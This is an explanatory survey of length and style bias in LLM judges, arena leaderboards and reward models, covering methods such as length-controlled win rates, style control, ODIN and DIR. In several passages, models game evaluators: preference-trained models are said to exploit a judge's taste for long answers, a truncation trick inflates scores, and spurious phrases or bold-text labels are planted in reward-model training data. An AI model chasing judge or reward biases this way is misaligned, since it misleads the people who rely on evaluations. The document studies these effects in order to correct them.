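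Someone can exploit this calculation by keeping a model's good answers that are about as long as the baseline's and cutting all the others to a few characters. The model then loses when its answers are short and wins when the lengths match, so the regression predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected win rate was 25.9%. They therefore penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes bad results to the model first and to length only afterwards. This reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. The penalty doesn't solve the overlap problem that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues raised, which affects models that nearly always write far more than the baseline.

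### How well the correction worked

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to answer in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. The table shows the win rates, in per cent, of four long-superseded models against GPT-4 Turbo, which is one of the four.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Normal | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
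| GPT-4 Turbo | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |

The correction reduced the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 41 points to 10 and left almost no variation in Mixtral's. It had less effect on the other two models. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher in its verbose version than in its concise one, down from 15 before the correction, and asking it for detail was enough to raise its score to that of the ordinary GPT-4. Some of the remaining variation may be justified, because a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful, and its length-corrected score should then fall.

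The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking was not corrected for length at the time, and its voters also liked long answers. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the judge had given length more weight than people did, but it is weak evidence of whether length still affects the corrected score.

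The correction also raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, 20 places on the leaderboard. Several open models that had gone through preference training fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the idea that such models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The paper also compares two simpler corrections that others had proposed. One averages a model's win rate on the instructions where its answer is longer with its win rate on those where it is shorter. This improved the correlation only to 0.95, and the truncation trick still raised the score by 40.8 points, because a handful of well-chosen answers can determine half the score. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It reached a correlation of 0.96 and was harder to cheat than the regression. Cheating gained 3.6 points under this correction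 and 8.5 under the regression.

A model can still raise its score under the regression by writing answers of the right length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* describes a small Llama 3 model trained to obey word limits. Its corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Ordinary Llama 3 of the same size scored 22.9%, and the much stronger Mistral Medium scored 28.6%. The paper presents this as a way to manipulate the score, though the model may have written better answers at some lengths than at others.

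The researchers instead state the desired length in the request. They set each instruction's word limit to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and used that answer as the baseline. Any answer over the limit loses automatically, so the tested model can't win by writing more than its opponent. This means the benchmark partly measures how well models follow length limits. A version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time and won only 29% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B exceeded it 10% of the time and won 38.5%.

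### Do judges reward ability?

A judge could be free of length bias and still prefer the wrong answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared judges' preferences with tests that have known answers. It first measured the correlations between four existing rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which an LLM judge compares answers to 500 questions, had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Arena-Hard's correlations with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, were only 0.51 and 0.40. Chatbot Arena's were somewhat higher, at 0.65 and 0.68. With eight models these figures are very rough, and a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

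Feuer and colleagues provide better evidence with their own benchmark, SOS-Bench (for "Substance Outweighs Style"), which combines 19 tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to test three Llama models before and after DPO training. All three improved on Arena-Hard, but their knowledge scores on SOS-Bench fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. The model trained on the Magpie dataset, for example, rose from 18.0 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard, while its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its other SOS-Bench scores rose, from 36.6 to 38.5 for instruction following and from 43.9 to 48.9 for safety.

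The preference training had therefore mostly improved something that SOS-Bench doesn't measure. That could be style, but it could also be helpfulness on open questions, which tests with fixed answers can't assess.

To find out what the judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues asked it for an overall preference and for preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across models, the overall score had an average correlation over four judges of 0.999 with the style score and 0.881 with the correctness score. This doesn't show that the judges decided on style alone, because the same result would appear if a judge formed an overall opinion first and then marked style to match.

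They also altered the answers of their best model and measured how far its score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Blander | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The penalties for sarcasm and for factual errors aren't directly comparable, because a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence while a factual error affects only one. The large penalty for shortening is harder to justify, since the model that shortened the answers had instructions to keep every factual claim. The judges in these experiments are now obsolete.

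### Scientific ideas in plain and fancy dress

Newer judges have similar trouble with research proposals. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* introduces SciStyleBench, a set of 600 ideas taken from papers at two machine-learning conferences, each in 15 variants. Some variants change only the presentation, making the idea wordier, grander, more confident or more emphatic about its novelty. Others change the substance by removing the supporting detail, adding a logical flaw or adding useful information. Four combine changes, for example by giving a hollow idea a visionary framing. Judges score each variant for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity, with no background reading or with one of two kinds of literature list.

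The benchmark has three measures. The Style Bias Index is the average difference in score between a restyled idea and a plain paraphrase of it, so lower is better. The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the substantively better variant gets the higher score. The Adversarial Win Rate is how often a strong idea in plain words beats a weak one in persuasive words. The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges. The recognition rate in the third row was calculated from the individual results.

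| Method | Style Bias Index | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt telling the judge to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Style report written by a strong language model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style report written by a trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The measures need to be read together. A judge that gave every idea the same mark would have a perfect Style Bias Index of zero, but it would fail the other two tests completely because ties count as failures. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this. With a fixed literature list, its index was 0.078 and both its success rates were zero.

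The extractor in the last row is a small model that takes an idea and outputs what kind of style it has, how far that style is from neutral, and what the judge should be careful not to reward. It helped the judges mostly by making them better at recognising substance, but style still moved their scores almost as much as before. The extractor also learned from the benchmark's kinds of rewriting, so it may do less well with styles it hasn't seen.

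Part of the Style Bias Index reflects real differences in clarity rather than bias. Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185 points, and a wordy or grandiose description can be less clear. If the five criteria count equally, clarity accounts for about two fifths of the index. The 0.702-point shift in feasibility is more worrying, because grand language doesn't make an experiment easier to run. These shifts can change which ideas get funded or tested. Restyling changed 4.6% of the places among the top five ideas and 15.9% among the top thirty.

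Human annotators thought the rewrites kept the same scientific substance in about 93% of the pairs they checked, and in 87.5% of those for the variant with the most hype.

### Changing the judge's instructions

A regression corrects a score after the judge has finished, but a developer can also try to improve the verdicts themselves. The simplest way is to warn the judge about a bias in the prompt. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with self-critique, in which the judge reviews its first verdict for a named bias and then decides again. The paper's formatting test has 500 maths questions, with wrong answers that use equations and step headings and right answers in plain text. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer on this test and on a similar one for length.

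| Judge | Length: standard | Length: warning | Length: self-critique | Formatting: standard | Formatting: warning | Formatting: self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning lowered accuracy on formatting for all three judges, but only by two to four questions out of 500, so it is best treated as having no effect. Self-critique helped every time, especially for the weakest judge. It worked best when the prompt named the bias. When asked to look for "any systematic bias", Claude scored 94.8% on length, barely above its standard result.

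Warnings did work against fake citations, raising Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, compared with 84.4% for self-critique. During self-critique, the judge often identified a citation as fabricated but still rated its own verdict as unbiased.

The wrong answer in the formatting test always has the fancier formatting, as in RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, so a judge that always picked the plainer answer would score 100%. A developer considering self-critique should also test it on pairs where the right answer has the fancier formatting.

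Rubrics list criteria and ask the judge for a mark on each. They are a popular remedy, but have weaker support. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges a rubric covering accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. None matched human choices on MT-Bench significantly more often than when given a minimal prompt. On LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, the rubric reduced Llama 3.3's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5%. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which detailed rubrics improved judging on reasoning tasks but worsened it on coding tasks when they included irrelevant criteria. The order of the criteria can also affect the marks.

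Soumik also measured bias directly, using 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in prose. His score, the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four of the judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The annotators agreed on only about half the pairs, so people seem to have no strong preference here, but there were only two annotators, and one of them was Soumik.

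Making the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced the markdown bias of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.68 to 0.49 and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0.76 to 0.60. But it also made GPT-4o favor longer responses, raising its length bias from −0.04 to 0.26.

A judge can agree with people more often while becoming more biased, so the agreement rate alone can't show whether a correction has reduced bias. When Soumik combined the rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second run in the opposite order, Claude's agreement with human choices rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its markdown bias also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

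Grading each criterion in a separate request is a more thorough version of the rubric. The near-perfect correlation between style and overall scores in Feuer's experiment suggests that marks given in one request influence each other. Separate requests prevent the judge from seeing its mark for style while it marks correctness. Wu and Aji's GPT-4 judge stopped favouring long answers with minor errors once they asked it about accuracy alone. Style can still affect the correctness mark, because a judge that can't verify a claim may rely on how professional the answer looks. Someone also has to decide how much presentation should count when the marks are combined, but the choice is then visible.

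### Removing the format before judging

Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before the judge sees them, though he didn't test this. This is easy for markdown, because a program can delete the markup from both answers without changing the words. The judge then can't reward headings, bold type or a useful table, so the method suits comparisons of accuracy better than comparisons of overall helpfulness. In Soumik's data the judges favoured markdown most for maths and factual questions and least for creative writing, so stripping it will matter most on technical test sets.

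Length can't be removed this way, because shortening an answer means cutting something from it. A language model could rewrite both answers to the same length, but like any rewrite, this might also change their substance.

Rewriting also can't repair a judge that misunderstands the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies judges that mark real students' maths solutions, which are messier than the ones language models write. The researchers took 72 solutions that the judge had mis-marked by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them and gave only two exactly the right mark. These were the hardest cases, so the result doesn't show that format never matters, but most of these errors evidently had some other cause.

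The choice of remedy depends largely on how the verdicts will be used. A regression needs thousands of verdicts and corrects only the final ranking, so it doesn't help when each verdict has to be reliable, as when labelling pairs of answers for training. Self-critique has the best recent evidence for that use, but it requires extra calls to the model. For a leaderboard that mainly measures accuracy, a program can strip the markdown and a regression can then adjust for length. Readers can still inspect each verdict and see how large the adjustment was.

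## Checking whether an adjusted ranking is better

A regression with style terms will produce an adjusted ranking even if the adjustment improves nothing. Testing for improvement requires comparing the new ranking with evidence other than the votes used to produce it. The fullest attempt so far is the Compar:IA study by Zilinskas and colleagues, which ranks 116 models from 137,293 non-tied votes on conversations in French.

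### Rebuilding what the voter saw

Visitors to Compar:IA can vote after the first pair of answers and then keep chatting. The public data contain the whole conversation, and 11.2% of the conversations in the study continued after the vote. An analyst who counted bold phrases in the full text would therefore attribute some votes to formatting the voter had not yet seen. The later text may also depend on the vote, since people who like the answers have more reason to continue.

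Zilinskas and colleagues therefore joined each model's messages up to the vote and measured only that text. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models produce before a final answer. They counted turns the same way, and 15,552 conversations had more than one turn when the visitor voted. Counting turns at the end of each conversation instead could have nearly doubled that number by including votes that visitors cast after a single answer.

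### Why the estimate for bold text keeps shrinking

The study estimates how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All figures in the table control for which model wrote each answer.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
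| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

The estimates shrink because the features tend to occur together. Suppose bold text and headings each add 0.10 to the log-odds of winning per standard deviation, and their correlation is 0.7. A regression that includes only bold text will estimate its effect at about 0.17, which is its own 0.10 plus 0.7 of the headings' 0.10. That implies a 19% rise in the odds, when bold text alone adds only 11%. A regression that includes only headings inflates their effect by the same amount, so the two separate estimates count the shared part twice.

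Including both bold text and headings in the regression removes the double counting but makes each estimate less certain, because only answers with a lot of one and little of the other help to separate their effects. At a correlation of 0.7, the standard errors are about 40% larger than for uncorrelated features, and at 0.95 they are more than three times as large.

The +11.0% for bold text isn't final either, because adding another correlated feature, such as how well an answer is organised, could lower it again. It also comes from a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes that had all the language measures available. On that set, the figure for bold text is +20.4% when the model includes only formatting features.

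Length, at +8.3%, ranks below bold text here, whereas Li and colleagues found that it dominated in Chatbot Arena. The two studies measure differences between answers in different ways, so their coefficients aren't comparable. The overlap between features matters most to a developer deciding whether to cut down on headings or bold text. It matters less for the ranking, as long as models that use a lot of headings also use a lot of bold text, because the adjustment adds the two together.

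### Vocabulary variety

The largest positive estimate in the full regression is for vocabulary variety. The simplest measure of it, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. This ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Repeating an entire answer would halve its ratio without changing its vocabulary.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore calculate the ratio for each stretch of 50 tokens and average the results. This moving average is almost unrelated to length (rank correlation 0.05). An increase of one standard deviation in variety is associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning. The estimate stayed positive when they used a different measure of variety (+12.7%), dropped French function words such as articles (+11.7%), or left out capitalised words as a rough way of excluding names (+13.3%).

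The effects of variety and extra length depend on how long the answer already is. Among answers shorter than the median, variety is worth only 4.5% and extra length is worth 44.6%. Among longer answers, variety is worth 16.5% and extra length 6.3%. People seem to want short answers to say more, but extra words add little to answers that are already long.

Vocabulary variety may not count as style. An answer that names five medicines and their side effects uses more different words than one that keeps referring to "some medicines", and also tells the reader more. The researchers accept that their measure may pick up technical and topic-specific terms, so they avoid calling it richness. A ranking that adjusts for vocabulary variety may penalise models for being specific.

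### Conversation length and task

When the regression includes only formatting features, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text is associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in single-turn conversations and 7.4% higher odds in longer ones. Adding length and language lowers these figures to 15.8% and 3.1%. The estimate for vocabulary variety falls less, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

One explanation is that bold text and headings help voters find the main points, and that this help matters less once voters have seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. Zilinskas and colleagues cite some support for the first half from research on teaching materials, a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which such cues improved what learners remembered and could apply. But the meta-analysis found no sign that the benefit depended on how much learners already knew, and Zilinskas and colleagues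 present the extension to chatbots as their own hypothesis.

They also warn that visitors decide for themselves whether to continue. People with harder questions or disappointing first answers may continue more often and may already care less about formatting, so the drop doesn't show that a longer conversation makes anyone discount bold text. Part of the drop may also come from counting bold phrases over the whole conversation, since twelve extra ones are more noticeable in one answer than across four. But length is also added up over the conversation, and its estimate fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%.

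The results by task are rougher still, because the researchers sorted prompts into ten types using French keywords, a method they haven't validated, and about a third ended up in "other". The estimate for bold text was +38.9% for advice, +28.1% for code and +15.1% for writing. For translation it was −11.8%, with an interval that includes zero. Code blocks are a better example of how a single coefficient can mislead. They have almost no effect overall, but the estimate is +13.1% for coding requests and −6.1% for writing.

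These figures come from a table of 45 estimates with no correction for testing so many at once. Two or three of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance even if formatting had no effect on any task. One of the strangest results, that code blocks raise the odds by 23.2% in translation, may be due to chance.

The effect of length also varies by task in data sorted more reliably by task. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. They used GPT-4.1 to classify what each user wanted, and its labels agreed well with human ones. The length coefficient was 0.334 over all requests but 0.156 for factual lookups, so an adjustment based on the overall figure would penalise long answers to factual questions about twice as much as the votes on those questions justify. This analysis is also purely correlational, as the researchers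 say.

### How far the models moved

Adjusting for formatting alone hardly changes the Compar:IA ratings as a whole, which correlate at 0.985 with the raw ones. The full adjustment lowers the correlation to 0.931 and moves 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. Models can move this far despite the high correlation because many have similar ratings, so a modest change in rating can move a model past many others. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b drops 19 places with the formatting adjustment and 48 with the full one, while GPT-5.3 rises 18 and 43 places, respectively.

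Models that format heavily fell in the adjusted ranking and plainer models rose. Across models, the change in rating has a correlation of −0.98 with the amount of formatting. The regression would produce this pattern whether or not the models that fell had been overrated, so the pattern confirms only that the calculation works as intended.

Style control had a larger effect on Compar:IA's own leaderboard, which applies it by default. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people who follow the field would find the new order more believable, but using their expectations to validate it is partly circular, because those expectations come from other rankings and from reputation.

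The adjusted ranking also has oddities. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th and stayed below Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model that was 12th. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Pro has 154.9 and Flash 140.3. The fall of Gemini 3.1 Pro counts against the adjustment if the rise of GPT-5.3 counts in its favour.

### The comparison with capability benchmarks

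Zilinskas and colleagues then tested whether adjustment brings the ranking closer to benchmarks that don't use human preferences. They matched exact model versions and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Models | Raw | Formatting adjusted | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many abilities | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
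| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench | Mixed questions with known answers | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot | Editing code | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

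The formatting-adjusted ranking has a lower correlation than the raw one on all seven. None of the differences is statistically clear, since every 95% interval includes zero, though the FrontierMath interval barely does. The interval for the Epoch index, which has the most models, runs from −0.079 to +0.054.

The seven results point in the same direction, but they are far from independent because the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models. They are therefore more likely to agree by chance than seven separate tosses of a fair coin, which would all land the same way only 1 time in 64.

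Even a precise result wouldn't settle the matter, because the raw ranking can agree better with benchmarks when style really does mislead voters. Suppose models differ in ability and, independently and by just as much, in something else voters like, such as humour. Suppose also that abler models use more bold text, in exact proportion to their ability, and that it sways voters half as much as ability does. In the raw ranking, ability then counts 1.5 times as much as humour, and the correlation with a perfect test of ability is

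1.5 / √(1.5² + 1²) = 0.83

Removing the effect of bold text leaves the two counting equally and lowers the correlation to 1 / √2 = 0.71. Here the adjustment correctly removes a bias but makes the ranking a worse guide to ability. The raw ranking will keep its advantage only until a developer trains a weak model to use bold text.

The opposite result would be just as hard to interpret. An adjustment could raise the correlation with GPQA by removing credit for clear explanations, which matter to people asking for advice but don't raise scores on a science test with fixed answers. The comparison with the Epoch index also leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which are among the models that matter most, so it can't be used to check whether their large moves were right.

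Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with LMArena's, which are also based on human votes. The formatting adjustment raised all four correlations, by between 0.008 and 0.072, but again every interval includes zero. Closer agreement between two arenas could mean that both now reflect quality better, or that their voters share tastes the adjustment doesn't cover.

### What a validation should contain

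An arena should publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend, and state what the adjustment removes. One adjusted ranking isn't enough, because gpt-oss-120b fell either 19 or 48 places depending on the choice of features. Scale AI already publishes several adjusted rankings. An arena should choose which versions to publish before looking at the results, so that nobody can pick the one whose winner they prefer.

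Each rank also needs a measure of uncertainty. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM Research changed the top model in one set of arena data by removing two of 57,477 votes. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing two at random would almost never do this, but it shows how small the gap between first and second place can be. Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so many models share a rank. The intervals in the Compar:IA study may be somewhat too narrow, because the data don't identify users, so several votes from one person count as independent.

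External measures should match the ranking's purpose. Benchmarks suit a ranking meant to show capability. An arena can run them on the models whose ranks changed most, instead of relying on existing scores. A ranking meant to show usefulness needs tests of whether people complete tasks better with the models it ranks higher.

The most informative check is an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Arena ran a small one when it launched its leaderboard for models that search the web. Each company's citation style could reveal which model had written an answer, so the site randomly displayed answers in either that style or a standard one. In roughly the first 7,000 votes, the standard style had a small advantage (a coefficient of 0.044), worth about ten rating points, and the ranking barely changed. With the larger set of votes, Miroyan and colleagues found no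 significant effect.

That experiment covered only the appearance of citations. In the same votes, answers with more citations won more often, and citations that didn't support the claim beside them had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as those that did (0.29). Nobody randomised the number of citations, so these figures have the same weakness as the ones for bold text. No arena appears to have published a randomised test of bold text, headings or length.

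An arena could borrow the design of *CITECHOICE* (2026), which studies which web pages AI search agents cite. For each page, a language model wrote one version in continuous prose and another with headings and lists, both from the same evidence and within 25% of each other in length. A second model, which wasn't told which version was which, checked that both kept the facts, figures and caveats. Comparing two rewrites cancels out any general polish that rewriting adds, as in the double rewriting used to test reward models. The weak point is that the checking was also largely automatic, with an AI-assisted review of 23 of the 113 pairs.

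An arena could test the effect of markdown by removing it from some answers at random. Suppose markdown raised an answer's odds of winning by 11%, the estimate for bold text, so that the formatted answer won 52.6% of otherwise even contests. About 2,900 decisive votes on pairs with exactly one formatted answer would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the site decided on each answer separately, half of all pairs would have exactly one formatted answer, so it would need about 5,800 votes. Compar:IA has collected more than that in an average month.

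The experiment would show whether markup wins votes, but not whether voters are right to prefer it. To help judge that, the arena could include some questions with known answers and check whether formatting makes people choose wrong answers more often. It could also replace the regression's estimated coefficient for markup with the effect measured in the experiment. The adjustment would then remove only the votes won by the markup itself, so models that organise their answers well would still get credit for doing so.

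## Training a reward model with separate quality and length heads

Style control fits a leaderboard's votes using model strengths and style terms, then ranks the models by strength alone. A developer can do something similar inside a reward model by training it to give each answer a quality score and a length score that together predict the annotators' choices, then using only the quality score. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model of this kind.

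Separating quality from length is harder in a reward model than on a leaderboard, where the analyst counts the tokens and only has to estimate a coefficient by regression. In ODIN, one network produces both the quality score and the length score, so training needs extra losses to keep them separate.

### How ODIN splits the reward

A reward model first converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, h. A linear head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. ODIN has a quality head with weights W_Q and a length head with weights W_L, which both use the same h:

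r_Q = W_Q · h and r_L = W_L · h

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two scores:

L_rank = −log σ([r_Q + r_L](preferred) − [r_Q + r_L](rejected))

Suppose the two heads give these scores to the answers about February 1900:

| | Correct answer, 20 tokens | Wrong answer, 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Quality head | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Length head | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.3 |

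The summed scores predict that an annotator will choose the wrong answer 62% of the time, which may well be true of hurried annotators. The quality head alone scores the correct answer 0.8 higher than the wrong one.

The ranking loss can't produce this split by itself. If the wrong answer's quality score rose by 1 and its length score fell by 1, the sum would still be 1.3 and the loss would be the same, but the quality head would now prefer the wrong answer. ODIN therefore adds a length loss:

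L_length = |ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

Here L is the number of tokens in an answer, and ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of training answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score has a perfect positive correlation with it.

Correlations in small batches are noisy, and the language model will later write answers unlike those in the training data. ODIN therefore also has an orthogonality loss:

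L_orth = |W_Q · W_L|

This is zero when the two lists of weights are perpendicular, but the scores can still be correlated. Suppose the quality head uses only the first number in h and the length head only the second. The weights are perpendicular, but if those two numbers have a correlation of 0.8 across answers, so do the scores. The loss helps only if the network also learns to represent length and quality separately.

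The full loss is

L_rank + λ_L [L_length(preferred) + L_length(rejected)] + λ_O L_orth

where λ_L and λ_O set the strength of the extra losses. Both were 1 in the main experiments. A quality head whose weights were all zero would satisfy its part of the extra losses, so ODIN uses weight normalisation, which handles the size of the weights separately from their direction, to prevent this. After training, the developer discards the length head, and reinforcement learning uses only r_Q.

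### What the ODIN experiments found

The experiments used Vicuna-7B, now obsolete, as both the language model and the starting point for the reward models. The reward models learned from 22,065 comparisons in OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked.

On test data, the quality head's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and two rank correlations were below 0.01. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1% for an ordinary reward model to 69.2%. But *ODIN* also reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the annotators had preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one:

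| Reward model | Preferred answer was longer | Preferred answer was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

ODIN reduced the gap between the columns from 47.5 points to 37. The annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN's quality head scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary reward model did so in about 78%. The quality head's scores had almost no correlation with length, but they still favored the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

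The researchers then trained Vicuna-7B with each reward model, using PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax. GPT-4 compared the resulting models with the original Vicuna-7B on 300 open-ended prompts. Since GPT-4 might favour long answers, they ran each method with many different settings, plotted the scores against average length, and compared the best results at each length. The original model averaged 220 tokens, and from 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's best models always scored higher than the best ones trained with the ordinary reward model.

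The setup of this comparison favored the ordinary reward model, which had more training runs and could use extra measures such as a fixed penalty per token. The per-token penalty helped, but less than ODIN did. A heavier penalty for diverging from the original model also limited length, but it lowered the scores. Comparing answers of similar length doesn't remove GPT-4's other biases, so some of ODIN's advantage could come from formatting or tone.

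Eight students also compared answers from ODIN's models with answers of similar length from models trained using the ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths tested, by a larger margin when the answers were longer. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, ODIN's models scored about 34.6%, compared with 33.7–33.9% for the models trained using the ordinary reward model. ODIN's models also scored higher at all three lengths on DROP, a reading comprehension test, but by less than one point. The other two tests with known answers showed no consistent difference.

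The quality head can remove filler from responses. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the model trained with ODIN replied in 18 tokens that the statement was wrong and the sum was 8. A model trained with the ordinary reward and a length penalty used 69 tokens to give the same answer, repeat it, say it was glad to have helped, and invite more questions.

### Why zero correlation is not enough

A correlation of zero can hide a preference for longer answers when a batch contains different prompts. Suppose a quality head gives these scores:

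| Prompt | Answer | Tokens | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Shorter | 100 | 0.25 |
| Simple question | Longer | 200 | 1.25 |
| Request for an essay | Shorter | 500 | 0 |
| Request for an essay | Longer | 600 | 1 |

The correlation between score and length across the four answers is zero, yet the longer answer to each prompt gets one extra point. The correlation is zero because the head scores the essays 0.25 lower overall. This doesn't affect the ranking loss, which compares only answers to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt equally also has no effect on the theoretically optimal language model, although it changes the measured reliance on length. Such shifts may be why ODIN's quality head still favoured longer answers, but the experiments didn't test this.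 A developer can check by measuring the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

The relationship between score and length can also be curved. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero although length completely determines the score. Training would then push every answer towards 200 tokens, even when the request needs a much shorter or longer one.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, try to solve this problem with mutual information. This measure is zero only when knowing one variable tells you nothing about the other, so it also detects curved relationships. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

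I(choice; prompt and answers) − λ · I(choice; b)

where I is mutual information, "choice" is the reward model's prediction of which answer wins, b records which answer is longer, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Neither quantity can be calculated directly. Minimising the ordinary ranking loss raises a lower bound on the quantity before the minus sign. To reduce the other one, DIR trains a small classifier to guess which answer is longer from the reward model's internal representation of the pair, while training the reward model to make that representation useless for guessing. If the representation contains no information about length, the scores calculated from it can't contain any either.

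On RM-Bench, DIR only slightly reduced the correlation between score and length, from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468. The theory guarantees a reduction only if the classifier is good at detecting length, and b records which answer is longer but not by how much. Part of the remaining correlation may also reflect differences between prompts.

A quality head that ignored length could still reward headings, emojis or a confident tone. Li, Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding "Yes, you are right." to some answers in a training set, mostly preferred ones. An ordinary reward model trained on this data scored 39.9% on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons. Correcting for length raised the score to 44.3%, and also correcting for the added phrase raised it to 46.9%, which is still below chance.

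DIR can also target formatting. When 0.7% of the training pairs falsely marked bold text as better than the same text without bold, an ordinary reward model preferred bold text 89% of the time, compared with 51% for one trained with DIR. But the developer has to know about the bias and label it before training.

### Other ways to split the reward

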